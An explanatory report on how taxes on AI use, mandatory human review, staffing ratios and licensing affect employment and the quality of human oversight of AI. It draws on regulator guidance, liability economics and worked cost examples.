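# Raising the Cost of AI Labor and Its Effects on Human Oversight

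## The four policies and what counts as human oversight

AI labor is work that AI systems or robots do in place of a paid person. Governments can make it more expensive by taxing it, requiring people to review what it produces, setting the number of workers a firm must employ for each machine, or requiring a license before an AI system may do certain kinds of work. Supporters usually defend these policies as a way to protect jobs, and often safety too, because they expect more people around a machine to mean more people watching it. That isn't always true, since a firm can pay someone to sit beside a machine who doesn't check it.

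AI agents are programs that work through a task over many steps with little instruction along the way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. Its method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses the time a human expert needs for each task to fit a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success. METR's main measure is the task length at which that chance is even. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent still fails about half the time on tasks at the edge of its range, which is one reason to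 want people checking its work. Models also fall short on everyday professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its own employees.

The effect of all this on employment is much less clear. In August, Khan (2026) wrote in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* that there was still "no clear evidence" of AI replacing jobs en masse. Khan also warns that workers who keep their jobs can still be harmed if software takes over their judgment and their skills and pay then decline. US state legislatures have acted without waiting for clearer evidence. Khan and Bernhardt (2025), in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, report several hundred new state bills on technology and work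 in 2025, and Khan found that the surge continued into 2026. Many of these bills have not become law. California's legislature passed one that would have restricted automated firing and discipline, but the governor vetoed it.

### Four ways to raise the price

A robot tax is any tax, or lost tax break, meant to make automated work more expensive relative to human work. South Korea moved to reduce a tax break for automation investment in 2017, and commentators called it the first robot tax. Proposals from 2026 target software and computing instead. They would use either a token tax, which charges for AI use by the token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes), or a capacity charge on each unit of AI computing power that a firm installs. At a hypothetical rate of $1 per million tokens, an agent that uses 50 million tokens on a job would cost $50 more to run, whether or not anybody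 read the result.

A human-review rule is a law or contract that requires a person to approve, check or make a decision that involves AI. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop." Washington State passed such a law in 2026. According to Khan, a physician will have to review any algorithmic decision that would deny someone a healthcare benefit. An insurer can still run its software on every claim, but each denial will also take some of a doctor's time. Review laws vary widely in how much they require of the reviewer, from bare "involvement" to an independent investigation.

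A staffing ratio sets a minimum number of workers per machine, vehicle, patient or other unit. Unions have sponsored bills that would require a human operator in every autonomous commercial truck on the road, a ratio of one to one. Khan and Bernhardt cite Long Beach, California, which limits the number of automated checkout counters in stores.

The last policy is licensing, which requires a firm to satisfy a regulator before its AI system may do work that the law reserves for qualified people. Companies in Utah did this for pilots in which AI systems prescribe certain medicines. The limiting case is a ban, which amounts to a license nobody can get. Illinois, for example, prohibits employers from replacing mental health workers or community college faculty with AI.

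These measures raise a firm's costs in different ways. A token tax grows with each use of the model. A review rule adds wages for each decision it covers, while a staffing ratio adds wages for each machine, regardless of how much the machine is used. Most of a license's cost comes before work begins, from gathering evidence and waiting for approval, though supervision conditions can add to it later.

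### Two aims, and a case where they come apart

A standard economic argument for deliberately raising a price is based on externalities, which are costs that an action imposes on others and the actor does not pay. Suppose a lender's AI wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand, and each of those applicants loses $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere on worse terms. The expected harm is $2 per application. If the lender pays none of it, the whole $2 is an externality, and the lender has reason to use the AI more and check it less than if it bore the losses itself.

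A corrective tax (or Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou) equals the externality, so that the one who acts faces the full cost. In the example that means $2 per application. If courts already made the lender compensate applicants for half the harm, the right tax would be $1. In general, with an expected harm *h* per decision and a liability share *s*, the part of the harm that the firm already has to pay for, the corrective tax is

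*t* = (1 − *s*) × *h*.

The harm *h* depends on how carefully the lender checks. If more careful checking halved the lender's errors, the externality would halve too, but a flat $2 charge would stay the same.

Lost jobs fit this argument less well than wrongful refusals do. When a firm replaces a $50,000 clerk with a $10,000 system, the clerk loses a wage, but the firm or its customers gain most of that money. Economists therefore treat much of the loss as a transfer between people. Some costs, such as unemployment benefits, spill over onto everyone else, and a corrective tax could cover those. The rest of the case for protecting the clerk is about who should fairly bear the loss when a cheaper method arrives. That case may be a good one, but it differs from the case for preventing errors, so a tax rate that suits one won't necessarily suit the other.

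The four policies serve two aims, protecting jobs and keeping AI under human control. Job protection depends on how many people firms employ and on what terms, while human control depends on what those people do and whether they can stop the AI.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows that employing a human operator doesn't guarantee human control. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, was watching a television show on a phone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes the case. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. No staffing law had put the driver there, but the truck bills would require the same arrangement, with one human operator in each vehicle. It fully met the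 jobs aim, since a person had the post, but it provided no control when control was needed. One crash can't establish a failure rate, and US investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention, which a staffing ratio alone wouldn't have fixed.

The legal paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this kind of post a "warm body" role, in which a person stays in an automated process to protect the job. The person only has to be present, and how well they contribute hardly matters. The paper also describes a "friction" role. Many harms come from the speed of software, so a person who merely slows it down may do some good even without catching any errors. For example, requiring human approval of individual trades would curb high-frequency trading however poor the approver's judgment was.

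A measure can also secure human oversight without protecting jobs. A firm that dismisses nine of its ten claims handlers and keeps the tenth as a careful reviewer, with the power and time to overrule the software, may have good control over its AI, but it has done nothing for the nine it dismissed.

### Approving, monitoring and sampling

Human oversight means people watching, checking and, where needed, stopping or correcting an AI system. Oversight is meaningful when the person also has the time, knowledge, information and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. The EDPS instead defines meaningful oversight by its result, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases, but the EDPS definition excludes a careful reviewer of a system that happens to make no mistakes, who is plainly doing the job but improves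 nothing. The conditions for meaningful oversight are also easier to inspect than its results, because an inspector can find out how many files a reviewer handles in a day without knowing which decisions were wrong.

In the closest form of oversight, a person approves each action before the software takes it. Crootof and colleagues define the "human in the loop" this way, as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. In a looser arrangement, a person "on the loop" monitors the system as it acts by itself, and can step in. The Tempe driver had that job. Monitoring takes fewer people because one person may be able to watch several systems at once. But the monitor has to notice trouble in time to act, and the EDPS says that vigilance tends to fade when failures are rare. Both arrangements let a person step in before harm is done, so the EDPS regards real-time oversight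 as the most consequential kind.

The cheapest form of human oversight is to review a sample of decisions afterwards. If a benefits office's software made 10,000 decisions a day, approving all of them at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or more than sixty full-time reviewers. Reviewing a random 2 percent sample, or 200 decisions, would take ten hours. If the software got 1 percent of its decisions wrong, affecting 100 people a day, the chance that the sample contained at least one error would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87 percent, so a competent reviewer would probably discover within a day that there was a problem. But the sample would include, on average, only two of the 100 people, and the other 98 would keep their wrong decisions until the office went back and looked for them.

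The EDPS makes both complaints in general terms, saying that sampling finds harm after it has happened and that people outside the sample have no immediate route to redress. It still accepts sampling as practical when volumes are high, provided reviewers look more closely at risky cases and those where the system has low confidence.

People affected by a decision can also request a review. UK data protection law gives them a right to "human intervention" after a significant decision that a system made alone, and the firm normally has a month to respond. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes this from "human involvement," which comes before the decision takes effect. A right of appeal helps those who know something has gone wrong and have the energy to pursue it.

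### What a reviewer needs

A companion chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), contains a usable test of whether a reviewer is really reviewing. (The UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law.) The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect it, take into account the data behind it, and have both the ability to influence the outcome and the authority to alter it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. These requirements apply to every decision about a person, so the ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks, which leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. This is stricter than the EDPS's view of sampling. The benefits office example suggests that a regulator concerned with each person's rights can't accept sampling because it reaches only two of every hundred wronged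 people.

If a person was meaningfully involved, the decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and the firm escapes duties such as explaining each outcome and offering a human review on request. Firms therefore have a motive to overestimate how involved people are. When the ICO looked into automated recruitment, most employers thought their tools only supported human decisions. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that in practice employers were using the tools to make the decisions. In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager has been trained to review every score. The manager reads the green applications properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.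 The manager's review of the green candidates may still count as meaningful.

The ICO's criteria cover competence, information and authority, but they set no minimum review time or maximum caseload. This is a real gap, because the ICO's own recruitment findings show that employers could not consistently demonstrate how they kept managers from relying on the scores when applications piled up. A manager with three hours to review 300 applications has 36 seconds for each, regardless of training or authority. The EDPS, by contrast, names sufficient time as a condition, and its account of Polish job centers shows what happens without it. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisors had the formal power to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so,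 and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

The British test is still provisional. According to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft will inform a statutory code of practice, and the contents page of ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated November 13, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator also gave firms until November 20 to submit evidence on AI agents, including on security, logging and who counts as the "controller," the party legally answerable for the data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The existing criteria suit a loan or job application, where there is one decision to review. An agent that works for a week may take thousands of small steps, and it is not obvious which ones a reviewer should treat as the decision.

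A reviewer with time, training and authority must also be motivated to use them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the power and understanding to override them. Many processed the notices without proper review because management had set targets for the number issued.

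## How a firm decides how much AI to use and how carefully to check it

Management set Robodebt's targets, and in most workplaces the employer decides how much work to give to software and how much time people spend checking it. A tax or a review rule therefore has to work through those two decisions. In the classic paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell drew a similar distinction for accidents, separating the level of an activity, such as how many miles someone drives, from the level of care, such as how attentively they drive.

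Negligence and strict liability both give drivers a reason to be careful, but only strict liability also gives them a reason to drive less. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for harm only if they took less care than the court requires. They will then be careful enough to avoid paying, but careful drivers still have some accidents, and the pedestrians bear those losses. Drivers have no reason to consider those losses when deciding whether to go out, so they may drive on a whim. Strict liability corrects both decisions because drivers pay for all the harm they cause, and every extra mile adds to the damages they can expect to pay. Similarly, taxi fares under negligence leave out the cost of these accidents, so passengers take too many rides.

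A court could in principle judge how much people drive as well as how carefully. According to Shavell, courts usually don't because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they are poorly placed to know. Firms will also tend to neglect anything else the standard of care omits, such as research into safer technology.

A firm's level of activity is the number of tasks it gives to AI, and its care is mostly checking the AI's work. A token tax affects the number of tasks, while a human-review rule targets the checking but also makes each task more expensive.

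### The cost of one AI task

Suppose a firm has a set of tasks, and either a person or an AI system can do each one. If the firm uses the AI, a task costs it

*c* + *t* + *k*·*v*²/2 + *s*·*p*·*H*·(1 − *v*).

Here *c* is the price of running the AI and *t* is any tax on using it. The AI makes an error with probability *p*, and an uncaught error does harm worth *H*. The firm's checking catches a share *v* of the errors, between 0 and 1, and costs *k*·*v*²/2, where *k* is higher if errors are harder to find. The firm is liable for a share *s* of the harm from uncaught errors, and the last term is the amount it expects to pay for them.

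The firm chooses *v* to make this total as small as possible. Raising *v* a little adds to the checking bill at a rate of *k*·*v* and reduces the liability bill at a rate of *s*·*p*·*H*. More checking pays as long as the saving is larger than the cost, so the firm stops where the two are equal:

*v* = *s*·*p*·*H* / *k*,

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

The tax *t* does not appear in this formula because the firm owes it on every AI task, checked or unchecked, so changing how much it checks doesn't change its tax bill. The AI's own price, *c*, drops out for the same reason. The tax does affect the choice between the AI and a person. The firm uses the AI only for tasks that would cost more than the total above if a person did them, so a higher tax reduces the number of tasks it gives to the AI. It does not change how carefully the firm checks each remaining task.

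Shavell's 1980 model has the same two steps. A seller first finds the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the harm from each unit sold, and buyers then decide how many units to buy. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) adds a tax on the activity. If there is a tax but no liability, injurers take no precautions. In the formula above, *s* = 0 likewise gives *v* = 0, however high the tax. If there is liability but victims don't always sue, injurers take some care, but too little, and they do too much of the activity.

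The tax *t* does not appear in the formula for *v* because of three assumptions about cost: the firm buys checking task by task, expected harm grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the tax is the same for a well-checked task as for an unchecked one. The result doesn't depend on the *v*² term, which only expresses the idea that the first errors are easy to find and the last ones hard. Any other checking cost that rises with *v* would change the formula for *v*, but the tax would still be absent from it.

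The assumption of a flat tax is the most open to challenge, since a government could offer a rebate to firms that check well, which would change *v*. Shavell leaves out taxes that depend on precautions because precautions may be costly to verify, or injurers may choose them after the tax is set. Both problems seem likely with AI. A tax office can count tokens from a bill, but it would have to find a firm's errors itself to know what share of them the firm catches.

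Shavell also explains why the liability share is usually below 1. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to whoever caused it, or may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A loan applicant whom a lender's software wrongly rejected may never learn of the error. An injurer may also be unable to pay for all the harm, which matters most when the harm is very large. In the formula, *s* combines the effects of all these limits. If 40 percent of the people harmed recover their full loss and the rest recover nothing, *s* is 0.4.

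### An example with 1,000 tasks

In this hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 tasks. The cost of having a person do a task is spread evenly from $0 to $20, with 50 tasks in each dollar of that range. The AI costs $1 per task and makes an error 2 percent of the time. Each uncaught error does $500 of harm, so the expected harm from an unchecked AI task is $10. The checking cost *k* is $10 and the liability share is 0.4. The example ignores errors people make when doing the tasks themselves.

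With no policy, the firm catches 0.4 × $10 / $10 = 40 percent of errors. Each AI task costs it $4.20, made up of $1 for the AI, $0.80 for checking and $2.40 in expected liability. A person can do 210 of the tasks for less, so the firm gives the other 790 to the AI. After checking, each AI task causes an expected $6 of harm, for a total of $4,740 across the 790 tasks. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

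| Case | Share of errors caught | Firm's cost per AI task | AI tasks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.40 | $4.20 | 790 | $4,740 |
| Tax of $2 per task | 0.40 | $6.20 | 690 | $4,140 |
| Full liability (*s* = 1), no tax | 1.00 | $6.00 | 700 | $0 |
| Tax of $2 that also makes checking dearer (*k* = $12.50) | 0.32 | $6.36 | 682 | about $4,640 |
| Required reviewer at $2 per task, checking easier (*k* = $8) | 0.50 | $6.00 | 700 | $3,500 |
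| Required reviewer at $2 per task, firm's liability share halved (*s* = 0.2) | 0.20 | $4.80 | 760 | $6,080 |

The $2 tax moves 100 tasks back to people and prevents $600 of harm, or $6 for each task moved. Someone who cares mainly about jobs might be pleased with that, but the other 690 tasks are exactly as risky as before. The tax alone would have to be $15.80 to eliminate the harm, and at that rate the firm would stop using AI entirely.

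Full liability leaves 700 AI tasks, compared with 690 under the other policy, so counting AI tasks would barely distinguish the two. But full liability eliminates the harm. The firm now pays $5 to check each task because each missed error would cost it the full $500.

A tax can still do some good where liability is incomplete. The corrective tax here is 0.6 × $6 = $3.60 per task. One measure of its effect is the total cost of the 1,000 tasks to society, which includes human labor, AI, checking and harm but not the tax, because the government receives it. With no policy, the total is $6,603. The $3.60 tax lowers it to $6,279 and full liability lowers it to $5,100, so the best available tax achieves a little over a fifth of the improvement that full liability would. This is consistent with Shavell's general result that the best combination makes injurers who are sued pay for the entire harm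 and uses a tax only to cover the harm for which nobody sues.

That ranking depends on liability working reasonably well. Shavell shows that liability alone beats a tax alone only if the chance of a lawsuit is above some threshold. In this example, the threshold is a liability share of about 0.21. If victims recovered less than that, the firm would check so little that a $10 tax with no liability would be better.

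Regulators could also fine firms directly for errors. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) derives such a fine for an employee who checks work before it ships. The employee checks the right amount if the fine, multiplied by the chance that an audit detects a defect, equals the damage the defect does to outsiders. In the example, the firm doesn't pay for $300 of the harm from each error. If audits caught one in ten of the errors the firm missed, a $3,000 fine would make up the difference, and the firm would check as if it were fully liable. The result requires that the employee be indifferent to risk, that the chance of detection be fixed, and that the authority be able to collect the fine. A small firm that can't pay $3,000 would not respond fully to the fine.

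Full liability eliminates harm here only because of the numbers chosen. If checking were twice as hard (*k* = $20), a fully liable firm would catch only half the errors. It would give 575 tasks to the AI and pay for $2,875 of harm, because finding the remaining errors would cost more than the harm they do.

This harder case also shows that a tax on activity is best suited to correcting the amount of AI use when another rule already makes firms check carefully enough. Suppose a court used a negligence rule instead of full liability and required firms to catch half the errors. The firm would comply, owe nothing for the errors it missed, and face a cost of only $3.50 per AI task. It would then give the AI 825 tasks, 250 more than under full liability, with the same checking on each. A tax of $5 per task would bring the number back to 575. Shavell noted in 1980 that a negligence rule combined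 with a tax on activity could be efficient.

The fourth row of the table shows a tax that also raises the cost of checking. This could happen if the firm uses AI models to look for errors in other models' output, since a token tax would apply to both. If *k* rises by a quarter, the firm catches 32 percent of errors instead of 40. It uses less AI than under the simple tax, but each task is more dangerous. Most of the benefit is lost, and harm is only about $100 lower than with no policy. The total cost to society rises to $6,767, so by that measure the tax is worse than no policy.

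### Adding a required reviewer

Suppose the law requires a person to review every AI task, at a cost of $2 per task. If the reviewer changes nothing except the firm's wage bill, the requirement has the same effect on AI use and harm as the $2 tax. The firm catches 40 percent of errors, uses the AI for 690 tasks and causes $4,140 of harm. Crootof and colleagues call this kind of reviewer a "warm body." The requirement still reduces harm somewhat, because the added cost discourages AI use.

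A good reviewer, who knows the work and has the relevant file open, can also make errors easier to find, which lowers *k* in the model from $10 to $8. The firm then catches half the errors, and harm drops to $3,500, the lowest figure in the table apart from full liability. But reviewing 700 tasks costs $1,400, which is more than the $1,240 reduction in harm from the no-policy case. The reviewer's time is also used up, whereas the government can spend tax revenue on something else. On these numbers the rule needs some further justification, such as the value of the reviewing jobs or of giving people a human decision-maker. If errors were more harmful, the reduction in harm could easily exceed the cost of review.

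The reviewer may also make the firm less careful, because courts, customers or the firm's own managers may hold the person who signed off responsible for the error. If that halves the firm's liability share to 0.2, the firm cuts its checking until it catches only 20 percent of errors. Each AI task then costs the firm $4.80, instead of the $6.20 it would cost with an unchanged liability share, because the firm pays for less of the harm its mistakes cause. It uses the AI for 760 tasks, fewer than with no policy, and a person signs off on each one. But the harm comes to $6,080, 28 percent more than with no policy, and people outside the firm are worse off.

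A much smaller shift of liability than that would cancel the benefit. If the reviewer doesn't make checking any easier, harm returns to its no-policy level once the firm's share of liability falls from 40 percent to about a third. Whether a review rule strengthens oversight therefore depends on how much the reviewer helps to find errors and who is liable for the ones that remain, and the rule itself may not mention either. The model also treats checking as something the firm simply buys, but a reviewer has their own interests and may check less than the firm wants.

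### Cheaper AI and the cost of checking

The discussion so far has held prices fixed, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that prices change in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result, so checking, more than intelligence, becomes the limit on what an economy can safely do with AI.

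The model represents this decision with two cost curves. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. The cost of verifying it is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for mistakes to come to light, divided by the expert's experience. A program that won't compile shows its error within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to become apparent. Firms automate a task when the AI costs less than a person's wage, and have someone verify it only when that costs less than their budget for checking. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms may automate them anyway.

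As computing power grows, automation in this model eventually spreads to every task. Verification doesn't spread with it, because computing power appears in the cost curve for automation but not in the one for verification. The widening gap between them therefore results from an assumption about technology built into the equations. That assumption may well be right. METR's finding that AI agents can handle increasingly long tasks supports the half about automation, but it provides little evidence about the cost of checking what they produce.

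The assumption becomes weaker if AI can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues consider a case where computing power drives down the cost of verification too, so the gap appears to close. They think this is misleading, because a checker built like the system it is checking may have the same blind spots, and they add a large penalty to the model to represent these shared errors. The argument therefore depends on how often an AI checker misses another AI's mistakes. Experiments are needed to measure this, and the answer may differ between, say, computer code and medical advice.

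If they are right about the prices, and the cost of the AI in the example falls from $1 to nothing while *k* remains at $10, the firm still catches 40 percent of errors but gives the AI 840 tasks instead of 790. Harm rises from $4,740 to $5,040 because the AI does more work and the firm checks it no more thoroughly than before. Catalini and colleagues expect a worse outcome, in which checking itself becomes more expensive as AI takes over the junior work that would have taught future experts to spot errors.

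Their second result concerns how much firms choose to check at today's prices. Each firm picks a level of checking effort, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Because the firm bears only a fraction of the harm from unchecked work, it stops when one more unit of effort would cost as much as that fraction of the harm avoided. A planner acting for society would count all of the harm. If the fraction is below 1, the firm checks too little, and if it is zero, the firm doesn't check at all.

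This part is a derivation with the same structure as *v* = *s*·*p*·*H*/*k*, where the fraction of the harm that firms bear takes the place of *s*. In the example, this fraction makes the difference between catching 40 percent of errors and catching all of them. The derivation assumes that firms bear only part of the harm, which is plausible for the reasons Shavell gives but will vary by industry. A hospital that patients regularly sue may bear a larger share than a company whose software gives slightly bad advice to millions of people.

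Catalini and colleagues add a reason firms check too little, which the simpler formula leaves out. When a firm learns to verify AI work, its tools and knowledge of typical failures can help other firms, but it isn't paid for that help. Even a firm fully liable for its own errors would ignore this benefit to others. Catalini and colleagues favor liability, mandatory insurance and public funding for verification, and they consider trying to slow automation futile. However, Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds that extra verification alone doesn't necessarily make people better off, but moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can.

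### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is checking that a firm pays for in advance. Suppose a testing tool costs $300 and would catch a further tenth of all errors, saving the firm $0.40 in expected liability on each AI task. Over 790 tasks the tool saves $316, so the firm buys it. After a $2 tax the firm has only 690 AI tasks, so the saving falls to $276 and the firm doesn't buy the tool. The tax reduces checking even though it doesn't change the tool's price. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, too, a firm that deploys more agents has more at stake and sets a larger budget for verification. The claim that a tax doesn't affect checking is therefore safest for work such as reading individual outputs, where the cost arises one task at a time.

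In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) treats safety as this kind of advance investment, made in data and training that make a model less likely to cause accidents. The study covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Tsoy considers a market in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build on it. Fees per token raise the cost of each unit these firms produce, so they use the model less, while a fixed subscription leaves their output unchanged. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. But the provider may invest too little, because the firms that benefit from a safer model don't pay it the full value of the improvement.

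The example has no such provider and fixes the error rate at 2 percent. If better training cut the rate to 1 percent, the firm would check less and catch 20 percent of errors instead of 40. Expected harm per task would fall from $6 to $4, but it would have fallen to $3 if checking had stayed the same. A firm that believed the error rate was 1 percent when it was really 2 percent would cut its checking by the same amount, even though its AI was no safer.

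Tasks also differ in how much damage an error can do. In another version of his tax model, Shavell lets the danger vary between injurers while the tax rate stays the same. The best single rate then equals the average harm, which discourages safer activities too much and more dangerous ones too little. A token tax has the same problem, since a birthday poem and a drug dosage may use the same number of tokens. Liability avoids this problem because the payment depends on the harm that actually occurs.

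Finally, the example assumes that people never make mistakes, which makes every policy that moves work away from the AI look better than it would be in practice. When 40 percent of the AI's errors are caught, uncaught errors remain in 1.2 percent of its tasks and cause an average of $6 of harm per task. If the people who take over the 100 tasks in the $2 tax case made equally harmful uncaught errors at a higher rate than the AI, the tax would increase total harm.

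## Taxes on robots, tokens and computing as labor policy

A tax on each AI task moves some work back to people, even if it doesn't change how carefully anyone checks the rest. Many supporters want the tax for this reason. They also expect AI to shrink the wages that governments tax, and they want to replace the lost revenue. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). The two goals conflict because the tax collects money only on tasks that firms still automate, so raising a lot of revenue requires leaving most of the automation in place.

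### What each tax measures

Suppose a company dismisses five customer-service clerks who earn $40,000 a year each and pays an AI provider $50,000 a year to do their work. The company saves $150,000 a year, and each of the proposed taxes would take some of that saving.

Bill Gates popularized the idea of a robot tax in 2017. Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva, would tax the salaries that the company no longer pays. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, he took the idea from Switzerland, where homeowners owe tax on the rental value of their own homes. The company would owe payroll tax as if it still paid the clerks $200,000. The tax office can look up what they earned, but in a few years the company may sell different products, and nobody will know how many clerks it would have needed. If a competitor used AI from the start, the tax office would have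 no past salaries to look up.

The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider suggested in 2018 that companies should lose the right to deduct automation spending from their taxable profits. With a 21 percent profits tax, the company in the example would owe another $10,500. The tax office would have to measure automation spending, so a company could pay less by describing the purchase as ordinary software. Losing the deduction wouldn't immediately affect a company without taxable profits. Bogenschneider has since proposed a narrower version to a US senator's staff. It would remove the deduction for interest on loans that finance AI or robots, but a company with enough cash could avoid the extra tax by not borrowing.

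Abbott and Bogenschneider also discussed a tax triggered by layoffs. It comes closest to charging for the harm people worry about, but the tax office would have to establish why somebody lost a job. A company can blame weak sales, or avoid layoffs by not replacing clerks who quit. The United States already has something similar in unemployment insurance, where a firm's tax rate depends on its layoff record. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, argues that this makes employers reluctant to hire, especially people they consider risky.

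A token tax avoids questions about motive by charging for use. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that the AI provider pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens. Providers could misreport the token count, so the company that runs the data center would check it. It would first test the count from outside the model, then fall back on a standard charge based on average use, and inspect the model itself only if both failed. Tokens are an awkward unit because models split the same sentence into different numbers of them, and the count also varies by language. A larger gap is that a firm running a downloaded model on its own machines never receives a bill for tokens. Irwin and colleagues leave that problem for future research.

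Their tax would apply only to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This matters for labor policy because the buyer of AI labor is normally a firm. The company in the example would probably owe nothing on its $50,000, since the AI is an input to its own service. Such a token tax could raise revenue from people who use chatbots at home without making AI labor more expensive.

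A compute tax applies earlier in the production chain. It could be charged on computing capacity or on the calculations that AI chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Irwin and colleagues consider a FLOP tax easy to audit but a high risk to innovation. A provider can reduce a capacity charge by building its next data center abroad, and either version would tax chips the same way whether they are used to replace clerks or to forecast the weather.

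The table applies hypothetical tax rates to the example of the five clerks. It assumes that the AI uses 5 billion tokens a year, that the tax covers business use, and that the provider passes the full tax on to the customer. The last column shows the tax if the price of the AI halves.

| Tax | Hypothetical rate | Yearly tax | If AI costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax on replaced salaries | 15% of $200,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
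| Lost deduction | 21% of AI spending | $10,500 | $5,250 |
| Token tax by value | 3% of AI spending | $1,500 | $750 |
| Token tax by quantity | $1 per million tokens | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Layoff charge | $5,000 per dismissed clerk | $25,000, once | $25,000, once |

None of these taxes would save the clerks' jobs, because even under the largest, the company still saves $120,000 a year by replacing them. They would matter where AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If the AI cost $185,000 instead of $50,000, the payroll version would make it cheaper to keep the clerks, but the 3 percent token tax still wouldn't. Taxes based on the price of AI also shrink as that price falls, which is when replacing people becomes most attractive.

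### Whether the tax system already favors machines

In an essay published in August, Gates argues for a tax on the grounds that employers pay payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off a robot right away (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens*). In the best-known estimate, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at about 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent.

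If those rates are right, firms will sometimes choose a machine even when a person would cost less before tax. Suppose a person could do a job for $100 before tax and a machine could do it for $115. After tax, the person costs $125 and the machine about $121, so the firm buys the machine and society spends $15 more than it needed to. Either a robot tax or a payroll tax cut that closed the gap in tax rates would correct this distortion, but the payroll tax cut wouldn't require anyone to define a robot.

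Muresianu, who writes for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, denies that the tax code favors automation. Companies can deduct wages in full immediately, but they have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years, which makes those deductions worth less. A 2025 law lets companies deduct short-lived equipment immediately too, but most long-lived assets are still taxed less favorably than wages.

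The two sides are partly counting different taxes. Muresianu looks at what a company may deduct from its profits, while the 25 percent figure also includes the income and payroll taxes on a worker's pay, which a machine doesn't owe. Immediate write-offs for equipment look like equal treatment in Muresianu's comparison, but they are also one reason the tax rate on equipment is so low in the other comparison. The wider count seems more relevant to the decision to hire a person or buy a machine, although the 5 percent rate is an average and will be wrong for many machines.

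A tax gap doesn't show how much automation it caused. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that changes in the tax system had driven excessive automation in Europe.

### When economists would tax automation

Most public finance economists start from a rule against taxing the goods that firms use to produce other things. Suppose a bakery can make a loaf for $2.00 with a machine or $2.20 by hand. A 30-cent tax on the machine makes the bakery switch to hand baking. Each loaf now uses 20 cents more in resources, and the government collects nothing because the machine stands idle. The government would usually do better to leave the machine untaxed, tax the bread or the owner's income, and give some of the money to the baker who lost a job.

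This advice assumes that the government can get the money to the right people. The main arguments for a robot tax apply when it can't. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied workers who had chosen routine occupations before automation arrived. In their analysis, a robot tax helps support these workers' wages while they work. The tax falls to zero as they retire, because younger workers choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also justify a tax by its effect on inequality, but arrive at a small one. Neither argument supports a large permanent charge on all AI use.

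Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi study workers who can't borrow. A dismissed clerk with no savings may have to cut back sharply on food and rent while training for another job, and the employer has no reason to take that into account. Slower automation would spread the losses out. Cheap loans or better unemployment benefits would help more directly if they reached the people who needed them, so the argument for a tax is stronger the worse those programs work.

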